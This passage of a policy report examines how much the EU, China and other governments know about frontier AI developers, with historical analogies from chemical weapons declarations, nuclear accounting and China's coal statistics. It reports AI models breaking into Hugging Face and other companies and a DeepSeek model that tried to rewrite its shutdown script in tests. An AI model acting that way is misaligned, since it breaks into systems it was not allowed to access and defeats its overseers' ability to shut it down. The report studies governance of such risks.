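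A British law on access would probably not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1. Governments can usually make foreign companies cooperate by threatening to keep their products off the market, but Anthropic was not offering this model in Britain. If London ordered a company to share a model and Washington ordered it not to, the company would almost certainly obey Washington, as Anthropic did in June. A law would help more with models on sale in Britain, and most with Google DeepMind, whose staff and records are in London. It might also help a company resist an informal White House request like September's, because the company could reply that British law left it no choice.

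### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has few leading developers of its own, the best known being the French company Mistral, but it has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

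The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including how it trained the model and how much computing it used, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents. If the documents do not show whether a company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code.

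A company that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, far more than the fines in the American state laws. On paper, the Commission can obtain an account of how an American company trained its model, which AISI's researchers do not get.

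These powers are weaker before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on sale or into service. Its preamble also indicates that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules, if the company does not need those processes to provide a product or service to others and they do not affect people's rights in the Union. The Act may therefore not cover a model such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It may also not cover a model offered only to Americans. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

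The summer's break-ins have become the first serious test of the Act. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers this kind of testing; if so, the companies could decline to answer. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Neither the Commission nor the companies has published the answers, so there is no public evidence yet that the Commission has learned more than the companies had already disclosed.

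If the Commission does learn more, it could share some of it. The Act allows it to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Britain might want to use this provision, but AISI is not a regulator, and the British government has put off creating one.

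## Does the Chinese state know more about its developers than Western governments know about theirs?

Chinese AI companies can rarely refuse an official request, and since 2023 they have had to file with the government before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American or British law requires. But the state does not necessarily know everything these companies know, because officials may not ask for the information or may not understand the documents they receive.

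### What a company files before launch

China's main rules on chatbots and similar products are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is true of nearly any popular chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms.

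The algorithm registry began in 2022, mainly for the systems that choose what people see on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A company files the algorithm's type and uses, along with its own report on the algorithm's risks. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du studied the registry's instructions that year and found that they included questions about the sources of training data and the use of biometric and other personal information. The public can read only a short description of each algorithm.

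Companies with generative models must then complete a second, harder filing. They apply to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the application before the national headquarters does. Chinese law firms that prepare these applications say they include a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The firms say the form also covers the model's architecture and the computing resources used to train it.

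Officials also test the models. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee at one company said a team of officials came to its office and carried out the audit in a conference room. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

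The Interim Measures also let inspectors demand an explanation of a company's training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and the company must give them technical help. CAISI and AISI have no such power. If the law firms are right about the form, the Cyberspace Administration has a record of the computing behind the main models offered to the public in China. American officials lost the right to demand this information when Biden's order lapsed. But a Chinese company files after it has trained the model, so officials would not learn of a training run in progress from the filing.

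### What the tests measure

The test questions and pass marks come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and in force since November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
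|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 per cent free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of the data | 98 per cent free of such content |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

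An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of them concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven violate other people's rights, including their privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

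None of the 31 covers a model's ability to hack computers, help design a pathogen, deceive its developer or automate AI research. The closest are promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, and a catch-all for other illegal content. An assessor could use these to ask a model about making a poison.

Even then, the result would barely affect the score. For some risks, a company needs only 20 questions each in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on any one of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose one percentage point, and it can lose ten points and still pass.

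The tests also measure a model's responses rather than its capabilities, so a model that refused every question about hacking would score well even if it were capable of hacking. American and British testers avoid this by testing versions without safeguards.

The standard also covers security. Companies should audit their code for flaws, check their models for hidden backdoors, and keep training systems separate from those that serve customers. These measures may protect a model from thieves and saboteurs, but they reveal little about how dangerous the model itself is. After an important update, the company carries out the new safety assessment in-house.

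Chinese regulators know about the larger dangers. They based the national standard on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The national standard dropped the passage. In September 2025 TC260 published a broader framework on AI safety that discusses loss of control and weapons at some length, but companies do not have to follow it.

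### Models that never reach the Chinese public

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company with a model like OpenAI's research prototype would therefore not have to file it, however capable it was. The exemption also covers models that a company sells only abroad.

New export controls may fill part of this second gap. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting any of them, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and restrict those trained on "important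 data". It deals more with what foreigners might extract from a model than with what the model might do.

The draft also has a large exception. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use a controlled model through a website, app or programming interface, because officials count this as a service rather than a technology export.

| How the company uses the model | Filing under the Interim Measures | Registration under the draft export rules |
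|---|---|---|
| Public service in mainland China | Yes | No |
| Only inside the company | No | No |
| Online service sold only abroad | No | No |
| Weights released or licensed abroad | Only if the public in mainland China also gets a service | Yes |

It is also unclear how the filing rules apply to openly released models. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have warned that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky without proper monitoring, and that the filing system is opaque even to the developers who use it (CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight*).

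China's less well-known research ethics rules might also cover internal models. Since December 2023, Chinese organisations doing ethically sensitive research have had to set up ethics committees and register them with the government. Outside experts must carry out a second review of some kinds of research, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake. The rules apply from the research and development stage, so in principle an official could learn of a model before its launch. It is unclear whether any company has registered a frontier model this way, and a developer could easily decide that a general-purpose model for its own engineers fits neither description.

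### Incident reports

China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than those in American state laws. Under Cyberspace Administration rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies within four.

These rules are about damage to networks and data. An incident is serious enough to report if, for example, it leaks the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The rules cover theft from an AI company's servers if it does enough harm, but they do not mention a model that deceives its developer or escapes its limits.

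If a Chinese developer's model broke into another Chinese company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the victim would seem to have the duty to report it, but several of the victims in 2026 did not notice the break-ins.

The Chinese state may learn more from an older rule. Since 2021, companies that make software and network equipment have had to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. If a Chinese developer's model became very good at finding flaws, the ministry might see a sudden rise in reports from the companies using it. This would be indirect evidence of a dangerous capability, and it would arrive only after companies had started using the model.

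### Party members, shareholders and security services

The Communist Party has members inside most large Chinese companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In state-owned companies, these organisations have a say in major decisions. In private companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, the organisations' formal task is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

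A Party secretary who is also a senior engineer would know about internal models. But no published rule requires Party organisations to pass on test results, and a secretary whose career depends on the company has the same reasons as any other manager to withhold bad news. Outsiders cannot know what these organisations report in practice.

The state also owns shares. In 2021 a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration bought 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and got a seat on its board, which lets it ask questions that other small shareholders can't. But that subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's news and video platforms in China, so the seat probably has more to do with what people watch than with AI research. Local governments have invested in Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, neither of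 which is a state company.

China's security services have the broadest powers. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. The 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to hand over data when the police or state security agencies need it to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must follow an approval procedure, but a company has no realistic chance of beating them in court. An American company could at least try, as a customer of Anthropic did when it sued over the export controls in June.

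The Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. A foreign regulator investigating a Chinese developer might therefore need Beijing's help, even if the company were willing to answer.

Such powers avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because a Chinese security officer does not first have to prove that a company meets some threshold. The officer still needs a reason to ask and enough technical knowledge to judge the answer. China's security services are most likely to ask about foreign spies, leaks and political dissent. They may also have asked about hacking by AI models, but no public evidence shows whether they have.

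### Official dealings with DeepSeek

DeepSeek's rise is the best-documented test of how much Beijing knew. The performance of the company's R1 model, released in January 2025, shook stock markets worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". If the leaders had been reading detailed accounts of what Chinese laboratories could do, they should have been less surprised than foreigners were.

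The surprise was only partial, because someone in the government had already noticed DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day the company released R1. But DeepSeek had published its previous model, V3, in December, and officials could have learned how good it was from the press. President Xi Jinping met Liang in February.

Officials then became more involved. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is correct, some officials knew about a training run while it was under way, and probably knew it was in trouble. American officials are not publicly known to have followed any company's training so closely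 since Biden's order lapsed. The Chinese officials, though, wanted Chinese chips to succeed.

Safety information has been harder to trace. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, write that official caution leads Chinese companies to keep such information confidential. The government may have received the results, but neither it nor DeepSeek has confirmed this.

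In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The newspaper's sources linked the talks to concern about American models such as Mythos. The officials must have had some idea of which models were worth protecting, but they may have got it from those companies or from public rankings.

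By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and licensing abroad, although the draft export rules were still open for comment. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced the registration, which AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes as state approval. Nobody has published what the two companies had to disclose. They registered less than a week after the draft was announced, which left little time to test a model thoroughly unless officials had started earlier.

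### Who would read the information

The Cyberspace Administration developed as a censor and data regulator, and its filing system reflects that expertise. Officials elsewhere in the Chinese system know more about frontier risks, but they work in several institutions, none of them clearly in charge.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, as its counterpart to AISI and CAISI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and found that it was a coalition of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main job was to represent China in talks abroad. It did not test frontier models itself. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that CnAISDA's website was at first only in English, which suggests that Chinese developers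 were not its main audience.

Its members include influential people such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its leaders said the government supported them, and Singer and colleagues found this credible, though the group's exact relationship with the government was unclear. In late 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, still described obstacles to turning the group's expertise into influence.

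Three of the member institutions do test models: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests cover the political content that worries the government. Others resemble foreign tests for catastrophic risk, for example by checking whether a model could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

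One advantage these institutions have over Western testers is that they need nobody's permission to examine many of their country's best models, which Chinese companies have released as open weights that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. CAISI can examine those models too, so Beijing may know little about them that Washington could not also discover. Beijing could know more about models in the months before release and about those that companies keep closed, and this advantage would grow if China restricted foreign access to its best models.

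Testing also requires chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on China's main AI conference, lists safety evaluation among the uses for which leading chips are scarce. A Chinese laboratory short of these chips may have to choose between training a model and testing one thoroughly.

The Cyberspace Administration holds the filings, but CnAISDA meets the foreign testing bodies. This creates a further difficulty for other states, because a CnAISDA scientist could speak sincerely about Chinese models at an international meeting without having seen any of the filings.

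### What companies have promised

By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had also endorsed a common set of voluntary safety commitments, according to Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The commitments included testing their models for safety and being more open about them. An industry alliance close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the pledge, so the ministry could ask how companies were keeping it, but the companies took on no legal duty to report.

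DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek sorts unreleased models into three tiers. L1 models are weaker in the relevant field than the strongest open-weight model, L2 models match or beat that model, and L3 models match or beat the best closed ones. DeepSeek may release the weights of an L2 or L3 model only with the approval of its own ethics committee. For L3, it must also show a safe margin below its red lines and keep written records.

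The committee has at least seven members from inside the company, who may invite outside experts. Published accounts of the policy describe no government role in the decision. But the policy creates the kind of records that American officials have no right to see, and an inspector in China could probably demand them. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models it plans to open without the safeguards of its online service, which should make the records more informative. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

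The official filings may be missing the kind of behaviour that an outside evaluation found. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, as 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the safeguards of DeepSeek's online service and 12 per cent of the time with them (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)).

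Nothing in the national standard would have revealed this behaviour. The "0813" in the model's full name suggests that the version dated from August, about three months before Concordia published its results. Chinese officials may have seen the results early, or only when they were published.

### The planned law

China's leaders have said they want to know more. A Communist Party policy document of July 2024 called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", as the Carnegie Endowment noted. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

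On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and would also set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, found no timetable.

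Standards for the whole life cycle could close the largest gap in the present system, because they would cover training and any use inside the company, which may be long. That depends on what companies have to report, which Wang did not specify. When Wang spoke about AI legislation in July, Wang listed the risks as data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information (Yicai's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026)). Wang also said that AI must remain under human control. A law built around that list would extend the existing filings but add little about dangerous capabilities.

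Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a stronger rule in a model law they drafted in 2023. It would require a permit to develop, as well as to offer, any AI on a "negative list" of risky systems. This could let the government learn about a dangerous model before anyone used it, but the government has not adopted the idea.

### How much does Beijing know?

People who think Beijing knows more can point to its regulators' experience. Sheehan argued in 2023 that the registry and the successive AI regulations were giving Chinese officials technical know-how, and that regulators could reuse these tools for new purposes. The regulators already have forms, provincial offices and inspectors who have sat in developers' conference rooms. The Cyberspace Administration could add questions about biological weapons or internal deployment by issuing an instruction, whereas Washington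 would probably need an act of Congress. China also publishes less than Western governments, so it could be running tests that outsiders haven't heard of.

Much of the evidence on the other side comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who found that China's engagement with foreign safety bodies had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of its own frontier models, and that its leaders' immediate priority was economic growth. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China regulates AI more leniently than its strict rules suggest because the government wants the industry to succeed. Officials with that priority have little reason to look for dangers that might oblige them to slow a national champion.

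The sceptics have the better case on catastrophic risk. Beijing probably knows more than Washington or London about its developers' training data, their political reliability and the computing behind the models they offer at home. But no Chinese government body is publicly known to have tested an unreleased Chinese model for dangerous capabilities with its safeguards removed, as CAISI and AISI have done with American ones. There is also no sign that Beijing receives regular reports on internal deployment, even ones as thin as the summaries California receives.

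There may have been secret tests that could overturn this judgement, and a foreign government with good intelligence might know about them. Still, the July 2026 talks and the October export rules suggest that Chinese officials were thinking mostly about whether foreigners would steal or copy Chinese models. If the leadership wanted to know what DeepSeek's unreleased models could do, it could have inspectors at the company within a day, but they would depend on DeepSeek's engineers to explain what they were looking at.

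## How does a government's ignorance limit what it can tell other states?

Suppose a state asks a rival government whether any developer in the rival's country is carrying out a forbidden training run, and the government says no. How much this should reassure the state depends on how likely the government was to notice such a run and to admit to one it had noticed.

### What "none" is worth

Suppose the asking state initially puts the chance of a forbidden run at 30 per cent. If a run exists, the home government detects it with probability $d$. It reports a detected run with probability $h$, which measures its candour, and never reports a run that does not exist.

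Other states hear of a run only if the government both detects and reports it, which happens with probability $dh$. So if a run exists, the government still declares "none" with probability $1 - dh$. If no run exists, it always declares "none". Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the asking state's new estimate that a run exists:

$$\frac{0.3(1-dh)}{0.3(1-dh)+0.7}$$

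| Detection ($d$) | Candour ($h$) | Estimate after "none" | If a run later comes to light, chance that the government had known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 27.8% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 25.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 17.6% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19.1% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.5% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1% | 0% |

A perfectly honest government that would detect only one run in five lowers the estimate only from 30 per cent to about 25. The estimate depends on the product of detection and candour, $dh$, so improving one has little effect when the other is low. Raising candour from 0.5 to 1 lowers the estimate by about 2 percentage points if the government detects one run in five, but by 15 points if it detects nine in ten. To bring the estimate below 5 per cent, $dh$ has to reach about 0.88, so even a government that hid nothing would need to detect nearly nine runs in ten.

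The asking state also cannot tell honest ignorance from deceit. When a government answers "none", the estimate is 17.6 per cent whether the government honestly misses half of all runs or knows about every run and hides half of them.

The difference matters if a run later comes to light, because the asking state has to decide whether the government lied. The last column of the table gives the chance that it did, which is $d(1-h)/(1-dh)$. If the detection rate $d$ and the probability of candour $h$ are both 0.9, that chance is almost half. If the detection rate is 0.2 instead, the chance is about 2 per cent. A government that exaggerates how closely it watches its companies will therefore seem to have lied when it has only missed a run.

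In practice, the asking state has to guess both of these numbers. They may also be correlated, since a government that would rather not report a run has less reason to look for one.

### The upper limit

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point general. Let $X$ be the truth about a country's developers, $Y$ everything the home government holds about them, and $Z$ what it tells other states. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

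$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$, the "mutual information", is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A rival that learns about the developers only through their home government cannot learn more about them than that government knows. Better drafting, more meetings and more skilled diplomats do not raise this limit. The same reasoning gives a second limit, $I(X;Z) \le I(Y;Z)$, which means the rival cannot learn more about the developers than the government reveals of its own information.

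In the example, the rival starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a run exists. A government with $d = 0.2$ has 0.11 bits of information on the question, and a fully candid declaration passes on all of it. If the same government's candour is 0.5, the rival gets about 0.05 bits. A government with $d = 0.9$ has 0.70 bits, so it could share far more.

A government can share only the information it holds, but it can hold more than its officials understand. If a ministry forwarded a technical file that nobody there could interpret, a rival state's engineers might learn more from it than the ministry had. This could happen with the filings that Chinese companies send to the Cyberspace Administration, whose expertise is in censorship and data.

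Leaks, company publications and espionage violate the theorem's assumption because they carry information from the developer to the rival without going through the government. The rival can then know more than the home government. For example, if a spy inside a company has already told the rival about a training run, a sincere denial from the unaware home government will sound like a lie.

### American chemical plants, 1997 to 2000

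For almost three years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, the United States could not tell the other members what its own companies were making. Some ingredients of poison gas are also used in medicines, ink and pesticides, so the treaty requires members to declare civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of these plants.

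The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states only 30 days to declare chemicals on its third and least restrictive list (acts.co.za's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* puts the due date for industry declarations in July 1997. The United States sent a declaration in May 1997 but left out commercial plants. According to Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, it left them out because Congress had not yet passed the law that would extend the treaty's obligations to private companies.

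The Senate passed a version of the law that same month. The House waited until November and attached the law to a bill imposing sanctions on Russian companies that helped Iran build missiles, which stalled the law again. Congress finally passed it in October 1998. Smithson recounts in *Still Rudderless* that federal agencies then argued over who would do what until President Clinton settled the matter with an executive order in June 1999. The Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to file.

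Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies sent their data to the Commerce Department, and the State Department reviewed it and passed it to the OPCW, according to *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). That publication came from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which in 2024 proposed quarterly reports from AI developers. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological weapon* dates the American submission to April 2000, while a later BIS publication dates it to March. By May the government had identified 84 sites that handled the most sensitive chemicals and were due for inspection, but it was still processing information on an estimated 475 others.

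The United States took about 32 months after the treaty came into force to obtain the legal authority and write the rules, and another three or four months to collect the first data. The companies had the information all along, and a Commerce official praised their cooperation. American officials must have known where many of the plants were, but they had no power to demand the figures the treaty required.

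### How other members reacted

José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, told Leklem in April 1998 that "everybody expects the United States to set the example", and warned that it could expect only so much tolerance. The American delay reportedly made several countries slower to ratify the treaty. Senator Joseph Biden, who later, as president, ordered AI developers to report their training runs, said the delay had made the United States "a violator of the Convention".

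The United States also lost influence over states it suspected of noncompliance. Iran had made no declaration by April 1998, and American officials thought India's declaration left out work on nerve agents. One official complained that the missing US industry data undercut "our ability to question other states on matters of compliance".

Other governments resented the unequal burden. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 and sent some of the inspectors to other countries instead. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that threatened to stop inspections at home until the American declaration arrived. By May 2000 inspectors had made more than 230 visits to industrial sites outside the United States, some of them owned by American companies. At a conference that month, many delegates welcomed the American data. Kelle (2000) adds in *The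 CWC at Three* that countries with large chemical industries no longer had reason to try to limit their own inspections.

These complaints were about fairness and the example the United States was setting. None of the accounts mentions any government suspecting the United States of hiding weapons in its commercial plants. A state that plainly lacks information may therefore lose its partners' cooperation even if they still believe it is honest.

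Many other members also failed to make full declarations. By April 1998, only 78 of the 108 members had submitted any declaration, and many of those were incomplete. Smithson thought the American lapse gave others a pretext for their own. Some of the problem has lasted for decades. OPCW (2025) reports that 166 of 193 members say they have passed implementing laws, and that some had to correct what they had told the organisation about those laws. It attributes these errors partly to poor knowledge management within governments.

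The United States now has a similar legal gap with AI, since no federal law requires developers to report their training runs or incidents. If Washington signed a treaty on either, it might again have to wait for Congress before it could comply. AI would be easier in one respect, because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with more than 500 chemical sites.

A chemical company knows what it makes and can enter the tonnage on a form, while an AI developer may not know what its own model can do. Everyone could also see that the American chemical declaration was missing industry data. If a government declares "no dangerous models" out of ignorance, other states can't tell from the declaration that anything is missing.

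### National accounts of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards deal with the problem by making each government learn about its own material first. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's model agreement from the early 1970s requires each of these governments to run a national system of accounting and control. Plant operators measure their material, the government compiles the records and sends them to the IAEA, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements.

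The accounts work like a shop's stock book. For each part of a plant and each period, the accountants calculate

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The difference would be zero if measurements were perfect and no material were lost. In practice it rarely is, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes or ends up in waste. Inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than these errors and losses could explain. For plutonium, they treat 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

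Even a government that keeps good accounts can be unsure what it has. In January 2003 Japan announced that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant. This was about 3 per cent of all the plutonium separated there since 1977, and more than 25 times the 8-kilogram threshold. Later recalculation explained much of the gap, but until then the Japanese government could not have said exactly where all its plutonium was, even if it wanted to be honest. It could at least state its uncertainty in kilograms, which lets other states judge how far to rely on a declaration.

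The accounts also cover only what someone has entered. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites they had been visiting. The IAEA has since sought wider access so that it can look for undeclared material as well as count what has been declared.

A government could keep similar accounts of AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips are also solid objects, and each can have a serial number.

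The stock book does not work for AI models. The equation can reveal a theft of plutonium because the theft leaves a shortfall, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train such a model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a single cluster of a few chips. A model's capabilities also have no unit equivalent to the kilogram, so a government could not state its uncertainty as precisely as Japan did.

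### China's missing coal

In 2015 China's statisticians published figures showing that the country had burned far more coal than they had previously reported. The total for 2012 rose from 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) found that the new figures for 2000 to 2013, measured by energy content, were up to 14 per cent higher than the old ones. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, in *Uncertainties around reductions in China’s coal use and CO2 emissions*, calculate that the revision raised the estimate of China's 2013 carbon dioxide emissions by 925 million tonnes, or about 11 per cent.

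The new figures came from a national economic census meant to cover every industrial and service business. Between censuses, large companies report their energy use, but officials only sample smaller ones. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* adds that many small mines and steel mills had opened without official approval, so their owners had good reason not to report anything.

Foreign commentators asked whether Beijing had known all along that it was undercounting coal. Dialogue Earth argues that poor data collection is the likelier explanation, because the revision that raised China's coal figures also raised its use of non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage, and a government trying to look green would be unlikely to hide its wind and solar power. This is a good argument against deliberate falsification, but Korsbakken and colleagues note that the government never explained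 why the revision was so large, and that earlier censuses had also moved coal figures almost exclusively upwards. After two such corrections, officials had reason to suspect that their current figures were too low.

China's provinces also had higher numbers. In 2012 their coal figures added up to 24 per cent more than the national figure. Officials blamed double counting, for example by companies with sites in several provinces, but the gap almost disappeared when the census figures for 2013 came in. A national government can therefore lack information that its own local offices have recorded. The same could happen in the United States, where California receives summaries of the risks of internal AI models and does not have to send them to the federal government.

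International bodies repeated the mistake. The International Energy Agency had to revise its figures for 2011 to 2013 once Beijing supplied new ones (IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*). As the data-processing inequality implies, an agency that relied on Beijing's numbers could not correct an error that Beijing had not found.

Outsiders could see that something was wrong by adding up China's coal production and net imports, subtracting what went into storage, and comparing the result with what users said they had burned. For 2012 this "apparent consumption" was 274 million tonnes higher than the reported figure. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) found that such estimates of China's total energy use came within 3 per cent of the government's revised figures. The estimates still depended largely on Chinese statistics,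 but different people had collected those statistics for a different purpose.

The same method would work for AI developers' chips and electricity. A state could compare the chips a country's developers declare with what chip makers have sold them. The method would not work for a model's capabilities, because no supplier keeps a record of them.

China's statisticians had decent data from big companies but missed the small ones, whereas governments know who the big AI companies are but lack information about what happens inside them. Aggregate figures are also less useful for AI. Policy can adjust to a 14 per cent error in a coal total, but a government that knows about 86 per cent of its country's frontier models may have missed the most dangerous one. China also holds an economic census every few years that eventually exposes such errors, and no government has anything comparable for AI.

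### Incident notices

Governments would need to know different things to keep different promises to each other about AI. They could, for example, promise to tell other states when a model causes serious harm or escapes its limits. How much they would need to know depends on when the deadline starts to run. If it runs from when the government learns of the incident, even a government that knows very little can keep the promise, because it rarely has anything to report. If it runs from the incident itself, the developer has to notice the incident and tell the government in time. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so Washington would have missed any deadline of this kind shorter than about seven months.

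A middle course is to start the notice period when the developer discovers the incident. The government then needs to set developers a shorter deadline for reporting to it than its own deadline for notifying other countries. California gives companies 15 days to report, so a federal government that had promised other countries notice within a week could miss its deadline even if the company obeyed the law.

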